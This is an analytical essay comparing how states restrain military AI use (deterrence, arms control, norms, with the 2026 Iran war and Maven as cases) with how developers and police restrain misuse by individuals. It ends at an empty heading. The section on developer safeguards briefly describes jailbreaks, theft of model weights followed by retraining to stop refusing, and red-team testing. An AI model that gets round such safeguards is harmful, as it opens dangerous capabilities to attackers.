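# Deterrence, arms control and norms for AI in war between states, compared with the measures against misuse by individuals

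## States, individuals and the tools used to restrain each

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) in war, and individuals can use much the same technology to commit crimes. The means of restraining each developed separately. Governments restrain one another with threats, treaties and shared rules, because no police force has authority over them. They restrain individuals with police, criminal law and control over access to dangerous things. The companies that build AI models have added their own safeguards, aimed mostly at individual users. It is unclear whether similar safeguards can do much about AI in a war between two states.

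A state actor is a government, its armed forces or its intelligence services. A non-state actor is an individual, a criminal group, an armed group or a company that acts without a government's orders. A hacker who breaks into a power company on the orders of an intelligence service is working for a state actor, but he is a non-state actor if he does it for ransom.

### What armed forces use AI for

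Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, says in GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* (2026) that the Pentagon is "a giant office building" and uses most of its AI for routine work, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance and moving supplies.

The uses closer to combat start with intelligence analysis. Drones and satellites record far more than people can watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images. Software can count vehicles and flag objects of interest for people to check.

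Target recommendation builds on that first pass. The best-documented system is the American Maven Smart System, which grew out of a Pentagon project begun in 2017 and is built by the software company Palantir. Image-recognition models scan live drone or satellite video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. An officer picks a target, and the software ranks the aircraft and other weapons in the area by distance, fuel and time to strike. The officer then chooses a weapon, orders the strike and watches the result in the same program. The system now also includes large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, so an analyst can type a question in ordinary English and get suggested courses of action. CSIS cites an assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a targeting team of about 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war team that had drawn on more than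 2,000.

The war with Iran is the clearest confirmed case of such tools being used in combat. The United States and Israel began their attack on February 28, 2026. On March 11 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in a video that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools", and that work that used to take hours or days could now take seconds. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," he said. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran during Operation Epic Fury* (2026) notes that he named no particular system. But *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), an article for the Arms Control Association, reports that other senior officials credited Maven with identifying top-priority targets and helping to choose the weapons. The further claim that Claude, a language model made by the company Anthropic,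 was running inside Maven during the campaign comes from unnamed sources in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days.

How much AI contributed to any one strike is much harder to establish. On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed over 170 people, most of them children. According to Klare, a preliminary Central Command assessment found that intelligence maps did not yet show that the building, once part of a military base, was now a school, and that it had got onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told *The New York Times* that new technology was an unlikely cause and that human error was the better explanation. Klare treats the role of AI in the strike as unclear, which seems right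 on this evidence. Speed did not settle the war either. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Iran was still striking at US forces in the region nearly nine months after the war began.

Other armed forces have comparable systems. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a white paper from a Harvard study group, describes how Ukraine used Palantir software to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence during the liberation of Kherson. It also describes how Israel used two systems, Lavender and Gospel, to select targets from imagery, intercepted communications and drone footage. AI also helps with decisions well above the level of a single strike. Military staffs use it to write and run war games, and researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China have used a DeepSeek model to generate military simulations.

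Drones can give AI its most direct role in the use of force. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Many military drones are not autonomous weapons, because a remote pilot makes every decision about whom to attack. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, cautions that public information does not always show how much a human decided in a given attack. Governments have argued for more than a decade about whether autonomous weapons need new rules.

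Cyber operations are the murkiest of these uses, since states seldom admit to them. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, cite reports from OpenAI and Microsoft that hackers affiliated with states were already using generative AI in 2024. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the paper takes to mean AI that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks.)

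### What individuals might do with it

Most publicly known misuse of AI by individuals up to 2025 was deception, such as fake videos of political candidates or scam calls that imitated a real person's voice. Shah and colleagues worry more about larger-scale harms. An AI system could help a criminal find unknown software flaws faster, or run whole cyberattacks by itself, so that one motivated person could carry out many at once. It could also guide an amateur through obtaining and releasing a dangerous biological agent. They rank biological weapons as a greater concern than chemical, radiological and nuclear ones because a contagion spreads by itself and the barrier to entry in biology is relatively low, though they are quite uncertain about this. They also judged that the models available at the time gave no meaningful help towards severe harm, but newer models have since replaced those.

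Societies already have fairly effective ways of preventing deliberate mass harm. Police can intercept an attack, and the prospect of prison deters most people from trying. AI could weaken both. It could give one person expert knowledge and something like a workforce, and help that person avoid surveillance, although AI may equally help the people looking for him. It could also remove the need for accomplices, who might refuse to help or reveal the plan.

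A government planning a war has its experts, weapons and staff already. On Cooper's account, AI mainly gave the US military speed.

### The tools between states

Deterrence is preventing an attack by convincing the would-be attacker that it will not be worth it. A shop can deter theft by prosecuting thieves, which is deterrence by punishment, or by keeping the watches in a locked cabinet, which is deterrence by denial. Punishment requires attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack and on whose orders, because the shop has to catch the right person. It also requires assurance. Customers who don't steal must believe the shop will leave them alone, since otherwise they gain nothing by being honest.

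Arms control consists of agreed limits between states on developing, holding or using a weapon. The parties check that an agreement is kept through inspections, data and monitoring, which are together called verification. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles.

A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct, whether or not it is written into law. Queueing for a bus is a norm that no officer enforces, but people glare at anyone who pushes in. Military AI has at least one candidate for a norm, the principle that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed this principle in November 2024, but no treaty requires it.

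Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that lower the risk of a war starting because one side misreads the other. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a proposal by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University for a hotline between the American and Chinese militaries. Either government could use it to tell the other that a strange AI operation was accidental or unauthorised before the other treated it as an attack. Neither government had publicly endorsed the idea at the time of the report.

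Non-proliferation means keeping a weapon, or what is needed to make it, from actors who do not have it. A pharmacist who requires a prescription for certain drugs does the same on a small scale. Restricting these drugs is difficult because they also cure people. Things with both civilian and military or harmful uses are called dual-use. The advanced chips on which companies train AI models are a good example, and governments restrict their export despite their civilian uses. Of these tools, non-proliferation most resembles what AI companies do when they vet customers or train a model to refuse dangerous requests.

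### Where AI developers draw the line

Shah and colleagues sort the ways in which AI could do severe harm by asking who, if anyone, means harm, because the remedy depends on the answer. They arrive at four areas:

- **Misuse:** a user deliberately has the AI system cause harm, against the intent of its developer.
- **Misalignment:** the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.
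- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing that it will.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes out of the interplay of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

The paper covers misuse and misalignment but not the other two areas. Its measures against misuse are meant to block bad actors' access to dangerous capabilities.

If an officer uses Maven to find an enemy radar station and destroys it as planned, the strike does not fit neatly into any of the four risk areas that Shah and colleagues describe. The officer intends the harm, but Palantir built the software for that purpose, so there is no misuse. There is no misalignment either, because the system did what he wanted. Structural risk, in this paper, covers only harms that no human or AI intends. A missile that hits a school might count as a mistake, the fourth area,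 if a faulty AI recommendation sent it there. Shah and colleagues name military applications as one of two settings where mistakes could plausibly cause severe harm, since competition may push armed forces to deploy AI despite the risks. They say that their four areas are not exhaustive, and they are writing about what a developer can do by technical means. The European Union's AI Act leaves a similar gap because, as the Belfer Center paper points out, it excludes technology intended exclusively for military use.

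Making misuse depend on the developer's intent also has the odd consequence that the same use can be misuse of one company's model but not of another's, as a dispute in the United States showed. Anthropic supplied Claude to the Pentagon for work such as intelligence analysis and simulation, according to its chief executive's *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). The company refused two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted the model for "all lawful purposes". Under DeepMind's definition, a fully autonomous weapon would be a case of misuse if it ran on Claude, but not if it ran on a model whose maker had agreed to any lawful use, even though the harm to the people attacked would be the same.

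The Pentagon responded by labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and courts have disagreed over whether this was legal. A judge in California blocked one designation in August 2026, as MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different rule, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Even the California judge accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier, so a company's intentions are only a weak restraint on it.

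DeepMind's structural category goes back to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). At the time, most analysts divided the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, meaning the person who abused the technology or the machine that failed. They give the example of the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, which historians still dispute, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and so helped to bring on a war that many of them entered for defensive reasons. In this account, the railways contributed to the war without failing or being misused.

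Zwetsloot and Dafoe saw a danger in how AI could affect nuclear deterrence. If AI let one state track another's submarines and mobile missiles, the second state might fear that it could no longer strike back after an attack. In a crisis, it might feel pressure to strike first, even if it only wanted to defend itself. War could follow without any AI system taking part in the fighting, and changing one person's behaviour would do little to reduce the danger. They compare the problem to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

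Dafoe also co-wrote the DeepMind paper, but it uses the idea more narrowly. In 2019 the idea was a way of looking at any harm from AI, including harm that looks at first like plain misuse, whereas the 2025 paper makes it a category for harms that nobody intends. War between states fits the older version much better, because governments choose force deliberately and under pressure from one another. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the American defence official Bob Work, who thought his country would take up autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed.

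Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can relieve that sort of pressure by binding everyone at once, but no authority can do this between countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that states could still build norms and institutions for AI if they agreed on what the problem was and where to draw the lines, and had the technical means to monitor those lines and the political means to punish a state that crossed them. Even then, they added, success would not be guaranteed. Police, criminal law and model safeguards were made for people who live under an authority, which raises the question of whether war between states needs different tools, and which ones.

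## Why the same tools may not work on both

The argument for separate tools is that a state and an individual could do the same damage but differ in almost everything that would help someone stop them. Suppose a hostile government and a criminal are each planning an AI-assisted cyberattack on a country's power grid. The country can warn the government of the consequences of an attack and offer it something in return for leaving the grid alone. It can't do either with a criminal it has never heard of, but it has police who may arrest him and laws that bind the company whose AI model he is using.

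### How states and individuals differ

There are about 200 states, but far fewer could fight a major war. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), counted nine with nuclear weapons, and no non-state actor is known to have had one. Many more individuals might do serious harm with AI, and Shah and colleagues think AI could greatly increase their number. Kyle Chan writes in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese specialists, that a few hundred dollars now buys access to models that outperform all but the best human programmers.

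States are easier to monitor than individuals. Satellites can photograph bases, power stations and large data centres, but they cannot detect someone using a laptop to plan an attack. The difference is smaller for AI than for nuclear weapons. Michael O'Hanlon, replying to Chan, points out that computers and biology labs lack the large, distinctive footprint that makes nuclear facilities easier to regulate.

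States also have more that other governments can threaten: their territory, armed forces and trade, and their rulers' hold on power. Individuals can lose their money, freedom or lives, but the threat of punishment deters them only if they think the police will find them.

Control over supply restrains individuals more than large states. A company that runs an AI model can refuse a user's requests or close their account. A large state can pay another supplier or train its own model, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggested. Individuals can also escape the company's control by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify.

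Individuals are subject to courts and police. The nearest equivalent for states is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action against itself.

### When a threat is enough

Four quantities decide whether a threat of punishment works. Let B be what the actor expects to gain from an attack, after allowing for the effort and for the chance of failure. Let C be the cost of the punishment as the actor feels it. Let p1 be the chance of punishment after an attack, and p0 the chance of suffering the same punishment anyway. An actor who attacks can expect B − p1 × C, and one who holds back can expect −p0 × C. Holding back is therefore the better choice if

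(p1 − p0) × C > B

The left side is the extra punishment that an attack brings. Good attribution raises p1 and also lowers p0, because fewer innocent parties are blamed. Assurance also lowers p0, and denial lowers B.

In an example with invented numbers, a state considering an attack on a power grid values the gain at 10 and the harm from sanctions and retaliation at 40. It sees a 60% chance of punishment if it attacks and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Attacking therefore raises the expected harm by (0.6 − 0.1) × 40 = 20, which is more than the gain of 10, so the state holds back.

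Suppose the state now thinks its rival is more likely to punish it even if it doesn't attack, so that p0 rises to 40%. The punishment is as severe as before, but the left side falls to 0.2 × 40 = 8, and the state attacks. The result is the same if p0 stays at 10% but the state thinks it can hide its role well enough to bring p1 down to 30%. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that this difficulty of attribution is one reason some people consider cyberattacks hard to deter.

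A man who intends to die in his attack does not fear prison or death, so C is zero and the left side is zero too, even if the police are certain to identify him. He will attack if B is above zero, so only denial can deter him. Say he values success at 20 and counts the effort of preparing as a loss of 5. With an even chance of success, B is 0.5 × 20 − 5 = 5, and he goes ahead. If better locks cut his chance to one in five, B is 0.2 × 20 − 5 = −1, and he has no reason to try. A fanatic who valued success at 1,000 would try anyway, but the locks would still make him likely to fail.

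Most criminals have something to lose. A ransomware gang wants money and wants to stay out of prison, so a threat can deter it much as it can deter a state, provided that the police can find it. A ruler who expects to die if he loses power may feel that he has little left to lose. Deterrence depends on whether an actor fears punishment, and both states and individuals include some who do and some who don't. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) adds a third case, an AI system outside human control, which may not weigh consequences in the way that deterrence requires.

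The chances in the formula are also the would-be attacker's own estimates, which may be wrong. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by the research organisation RAND, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about a technology, whatever it can really do. His methods of averting attacks include denial, punishment and rewards for restraint, such as sharing technology. These rewards add to the left side of the formula.

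States can try to correct one another's estimates. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists what this takes: clear red lines that the other side knows about and someone can monitor, and a threatening state with both the means and the will to act. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States threaten sanctions and diplomatic penalties against governments that steal or sabotage its AI, but keep the public version of the policy less specific than the internal one. A vague policy leaves the government free to choose its response, but its rival then has to guess p1. A government can't tailor its threats to individuals in this way, so it publishes a criminal code and hopes that they take it seriously.

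### Why numbers matter

Even good deterrence sometimes fails. Suppose that n actors each attack with probability q over some period, and that none of them affects the others. The chance that nobody attacks is (1 − q)^n, so the chance of at least one attack is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If two states each attack with a probability of 1%, the chance of at least one attack is about 2%. If 100,000 individuals each attack with a probability of 0.01%, the chance is over 99.9%, and on average there would be ten attacks, although each person is a hundred times less likely to attack than either state. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real probabilities for either group, but they show how hard it is to prevent every attack when there are many potential attackers. Even if the police stopped 99 out of every 100 attacks, the chance that at least one got through would still be about 10%. To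 reduce that to 2%, the probability of each person carrying out an attack that gets through would have to fall to about one in five million.

The formula counts attacks, not victims. Ten ransomware attacks would do far less harm than one nuclear war, so the comparison matters most if technology lets an individual do damage on the scale of a state. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, considered an extreme case in which 3,000 molecular biologists know how to bring down civilisation and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. On those assumptions, civilisation has an even chance of lasting 231 years. With 30,000 biologists, the figure is 23 years.

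Sotos's earlier paper, *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), used data from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, to estimate a median survival time of decades to centuries. Sotos thinks that one in a million is probably too low, but it is still an assumption. A figure ten times smaller would raise the 231 years to 2,310.

There is also some doubt about whether small groups are becoming more dangerous. The economist Robin Hanson wrote in a 2018 blog post, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he had not yet seen a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs, hacking or several other means of harm. He later added a comment from the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had also found no strong trend. This is a good reason to be suspicious of large values of n. But both wrote before AI models could give amateurs expert help, so what they reported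 is weaker evidence about the future now than it was in 2018.

James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects AI to leave nuclear deterrence between the great powers intact. He sees a larger danger in individuals and small groups gaining weapons of mass destruction and new means of subversion. Samuel Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, ranks war as the biggest threat because it is so severe and because new technologies have often proved destructive through war. Martin says his scores rest on intuition, so they can't settle the matter. The disagreement is partly about whether to worry more about the frequency of attacks or their severity.

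The calculation for two states has a further problem, because rival states don't act independently. If one attacks, the other will very probably hit back. With each state's probability fixed at 1%, this link would lower the chance of at least one attack from 2% towards 1%, because the two attacks would tend to come together. But each probability can rise, because a state that suspects its rival of preparing an attack has a reason to strike first, and the rival knows this and has the same reason. Individuals influence one another too, since a notorious attack can inspire imitators, but they don't generally attack for fear that their victims will attack first.

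### Restraint between two rivals

States also feel this fear in peacetime. Even if a state buys drones only to defend itself, it makes its neighbour less safe, so the neighbour buys drones too. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma.

A table of payoffs helps to show when the two states can get out of it. The numbers below come from *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on a possible race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. State A's payoff comes first in each cell. (The paper prints the unequal pairs the other way round.)

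| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 10 by holding back and only 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Each state therefore wants to do whatever the other does, and the paper calls this a trust dilemma. Suppose A thinks that B will hold back with probability r. Holding back is then worth 10r to A, and racing is worth 2r + (1 − r). With these numbers, A needs only a little trust in B, because it should hold back if r is more than 1/9.

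If the 2 in the table is changed to 12, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A and B each get more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 10 each by holding back. Trust doesn't help in a single round, because A would do best by racing even if it were certain that B would hold back.

A lot depends on how much a state gains by racing alone. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the gain is small because even the state winning a race to superintelligence would face serious dangers. Its rivals might attack before it finished, it might lose control of the system, or the few people who controlled the system might seize power at home. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. In that model, a state's security is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that slows down for safety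 becomes less secure immediately, while the danger of losing control lies in the future.

The prisoner's dilemma is probably the better model of most military AI in use today. A program that ranks targets faster will not overthrow the government that bought it, so the dangers that limit the payoff to 2 in the table mostly disappear. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios, uses the prisoner's dilemma for two mid-sized states negotiating over autonomous weapons. Each state does best if it builds them while the other abstains.

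The two states may also have nothing to agree on. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which each player gets 2 points per round if both cut corners on safety and 1 point if both are careful. Players do better overall by both being careful only if the risk of disaster that a player builds up by cutting corners can exceed about 13%. Governments that see little danger in military AI may think their own risk is below that threshold. More trust would not lead them to negotiate, but evidence of the danger might.

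When an agreement would benefit both states, each has reason to keep it only if the other does. *The Manhattan Trap* suggests that one state could credibly promise to hold back on condition that the other does. Restraint can also be possible in a prisoner's dilemma if the rivalry lasts for years, because a state that cheats may lose its rival's future cooperation. In both cases the states need some way to check on each other, which is why verification is so prominent in models of arms control.

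A state can refuse to limit its weapons until its rivals accept the same limits. Policing doesn't need this kind of reciprocity, because the law binds individuals whether or not they or anyone else agree to it.

Reciprocity gets harder as more states develop AI. *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that an agreement would then have to satisfy more governments, and that a long war between the leading powers could prevent any agreement. Leaders may also be unwilling to punish violations, though the paper adds that those worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to enforce a deal.

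### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" contains perhaps the best-known argument that war between states and misuse by individuals need different remedies. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

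Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which police can't reliably stop every individual, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people and governments have a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

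Bostrom calls the danger from individuals "easy nukes". He asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A few people would set one off even if it meant great harm to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. Threats would not deter them, and nobody could remove all the glass and metal from the economy.

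He suggests that even halving this group might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because for some weapons a single willing user would be enough. That leaves preventive policing, which means catching people while they are still preparing. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and AI watches the recordings for suspicious activity. He calculates that at about $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of world economic output.

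The danger from states is a "safe first strike." If submarines were easy to track, as in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example, and missile launches were hard to detect, as Bostrom adds, only the superpower that attacked first would survive. The potential attackers are few and have ordinary motives, but the situation rewards them for attacking. Perfect domestic policing would not prevent this, because the state itself is the attacker. Such policing might even do harm, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were very good at taxing and conscripting their people.

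Bostrom's remedy in this case is global governance strong enough to make states disarm and accept inspections. Changing the attitudes of a few governments could also help a great deal, since Finland and Sweden would have little to fear from each other even with such weapons. He names swarms of killer drones and AI among the technologies that could create this kind of vulnerability.

"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes two other types of vulnerability. In "worse global warming", many actors each do slight damage because they have an incentive to, and the total is catastrophic. In "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment accidentally destroys the planet. Some dangers need both of the main remedies, preventive policing and global governance. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, every state would have to police its own population, and a single state that refused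 would put all the others at risk.

Most critics have objected to the remedies. Bostrom concedes that mass surveillance could protect despots and that a captured world government might be impossible to remove, but he leaves open whether the remedies would do more good than harm. Hanson objects that anyone looking for unrecognised benefits of stronger government should look equally hard for unrecognised drawbacks, and that extreme scenarios are a poor basis for policy. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, worry about who would decide what threatens humanity. They think that security measures taken in humanity's name could serve a global security elite.

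The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that totalitarian control may itself produce people who want to destroy civilisation. His main illustration is a character in a Chinese science-fiction novel, which is thin evidence, though the idea is not far-fetched. He would rather map dangerous technologies before anyone invents them and work to prevent radicalisation. Martin describes a related problem, in which surveillance needed against rogue actors gradually spreads to other purposes.

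These are strong reasons not to build Bostrom's surveillance system, but they are weaker objections to his distinction between the two dangers. Someone who rejects both the freedom tag and world government can still accept that policing doesn't stop a state from striking first, and that a treaty between governments doesn't by itself stop a lone attacker.

### Where the division breaks down

The more basic objection is that states and individuals are not so separate. Qi Haotian, writing in the same collection as Chan, argues that AI models, data, talent and cloud services all move between them, and that private companies often sit between state regulation and private use. States also act through proxies such as criminal hackers, which lets them deny responsibility. Some armed groups also resemble states. Islamic State governed cities and sold oil from fields in Syria and Iraq, which gave its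 enemies many targets to bomb.

An individual can create a problem of deterrence between governments. Chan describes an attacker who disguises an attack to look like it came from another country. If the disguise works, the victim will punish an innocent government, which raises the p0 in the formula for everyone. A hotline like Jiang's, which Chan also recommends, could help the American and Chinese governments identify the source before either retaliated, so a tool of diplomacy between states could also limit the harm an individual can do.

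*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends different tools against rival states and rogue actors. Against malicious use, it recommends refusal training and identity checks on customers. To deter rival states, it recommends announcing thresholds for escalation and preparing cyberattacks on their data centres. Yet its measures against malicious use also include cooperation between countries on non-proliferation, because a criminal whom American companies turn away can try a Chinese model instead.

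Defences often work even if the defender doesn't know who the attacker is. If the power company in the opening example repairs the flaws in its software, it lowers B for both a foreign intelligence service and a ransomware gang, although the repairs won't protect its power stations from missiles.

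## How misuse by individuals is restrained, and where those measures stop at states

If an individual wants to use AI to do serious harm, the company that built the model can refuse to help, a supplier can refuse to sell them materials, and the police can arrest them. A government can get around most of these obstacles.

### What the developer does

A developer first needs to know whether its model could do serious harm. In the approach Shah and colleagues describe for Google DeepMind, the company writes a set of tasks that stand in for a dangerous skill and decides what score would make misuse plausible. It then tests the model on those tasks without safeguards. If the model scores below that level, the company adds no special protection for that skill, so a test that underrates the model leaves it unprotected.

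If the score is high enough to worry about, the developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Users try to get round this training with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make the model answer anyway. Removing the dangerous knowledge altogether would be better, but Shah and colleagues say this has proved technically hard to achieve and may damage useful abilities. For example, a model that knew nothing about viruses couldn't help anyone develop a vaccine.

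The developer can also decide who gets to use the model. It might let a hospital's security team use the model to search the hospital's own software for flaws, but refuse the same request from someone who won't give a name. Programs called classifiers estimate how likely each conversation is to be harmful, and staff can read the suspicious ones. The developer can then restrict or close the user's account. A banned user may open another account, so bans work much better if the developer knows who its customers are.

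All of these safeguards fail if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. A thief can run the model on his own computers, where nobody is watching, and train it to stop refusing. Shah and colleagues want to limit the number of employees who can access the weights on their own, and to have everyone else work through software that doesn't let them copy the weights.

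A developer can check whether its safeguards are good enough by asking testers to try to misuse the model. A real attacker may try much harder than the testers, so Shah and colleagues suggest giving them an advantage, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. The tests show roughly how hard it is to get at a dangerous skill, but nobody yet knows how to turn that into an estimate of the overall risk.

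Some evidence suggests that language models' safeguards seldom hinder ordinary users. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners access to several language models for difficult biology problems, and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. Most dual-use information is harmless in most hands, so this doesn't show that they could have got instructions for a weapon.

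### How much AI helps a beginner

Refusals matter only if the model's answers would have helped. The largest public test of this in a real laboratory is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly gave 77 of them access to both language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only.

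Each participant had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions. Three of the tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy. Together, these served as a proxy for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to show whether AI made a difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from a success rate about a quarter as high with AI to one 2.6 times as high. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, so they overestimated both how well the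 beginners would do and how much AI would help them.

The trial showed some signs of a small benefit from AI. About 69% of the people with AI succeeded in growing cells, against 55% of the others, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The researchers pooled the results after the trial and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong. Over the weeks, people with AI became less confident in it, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

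The trial probably understates what AI can do now, because participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the end. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much AI could help, not how well a full set of safeguards would have limited that help.

Zhang found a much larger effect in work done entirely on a computer. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and the models alone often did better still. The two studies are consistent if AI supplies knowledge much more readily than manual skill. The need for manual skill would then give some protection against an amateur trying to make a biological weapon, but very little against a hacker, who works entirely on a computer.

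### Materials and criminal law

Hong and colleagues supplied the cells, DNA and equipment. A terrorist would have to obtain his own, which gives others another chance to stop him. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This screening works regardless of which AI model the customer used, if any. It works less well if some suppliers don't check, because a customer refused by one company can try another. Most cyberattacks have no equivalent checkpoint, since the only materials needed are a computer and an internet connection.

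Criminal law lets the police arrest people who are still preparing an attack, and UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires every state to have such laws for weapons of mass destruction. The deterrent effect of criminal law depends on the chance and severity of punishment. If innocent people run no risk of punishment, the formula for deterrence multiplies the two, so a 50% chance of two years in prison counts the same as a 10% chance of ten years, because both come to one expected year.

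In practice, criminals seem to respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity. Criminologist Daniel Nagin's research review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), found much more consistent evidence that certainty deters crime than that severity does. The chance of getting caught mattered most, and lengthening already long sentences seemed to add little deterrence.

If Nagin is right, a government can't easily use longer sentences to offset AI that helps criminals hide. It would do better to catch more of them. AI companies may be able to help, because a criminal who plans an attack with a chatbot leaves a record with the company that runs it.

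### What a government can do instead

A large state that wants AI to help its armed forces find targets and break into foreign networks can train its own model and decide what the model will refuse. If the model scored high for hacking in a test for dangerous capabilities, an intelligence service would conclude that it was ready to use, whereas DeepMind would respond to such a score by adding safeguards.

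A state can also use another country's models. Intelligence services are experienced in using false identities and front companies, so an identity check that stops most criminals may not stop them. Companies do sometimes catch state hackers using their commercial services. If a company closes the hackers' accounts, the state loses some time and has to hide its identity better on the next attempt.

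Security for model weights is the one measure that developers should design with governments in mind, because intelligence services are the most capable thieves. A company can limit the number of employees with access, but an intelligence service can bribe or threaten one of those who remain. The company also can't recall weights once they have been copied, whereas it can close an account after it discovers misuse.

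Criminal law and controls on materials are weaker still against a state. A government with its own laboratories doesn't need to order DNA from a company that might refuse, and it doesn't normally prosecute officers who carry out its orders. It may also be able to change a law that restricts it, or exempt its armed forces.

Small states have fewer of these choices. A government with no advanced AI company, few chips and a weak intelligence service may depend on foreign suppliers almost as much as a criminal gang does, although both the government and the gang can download a model.

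### Open-weight models

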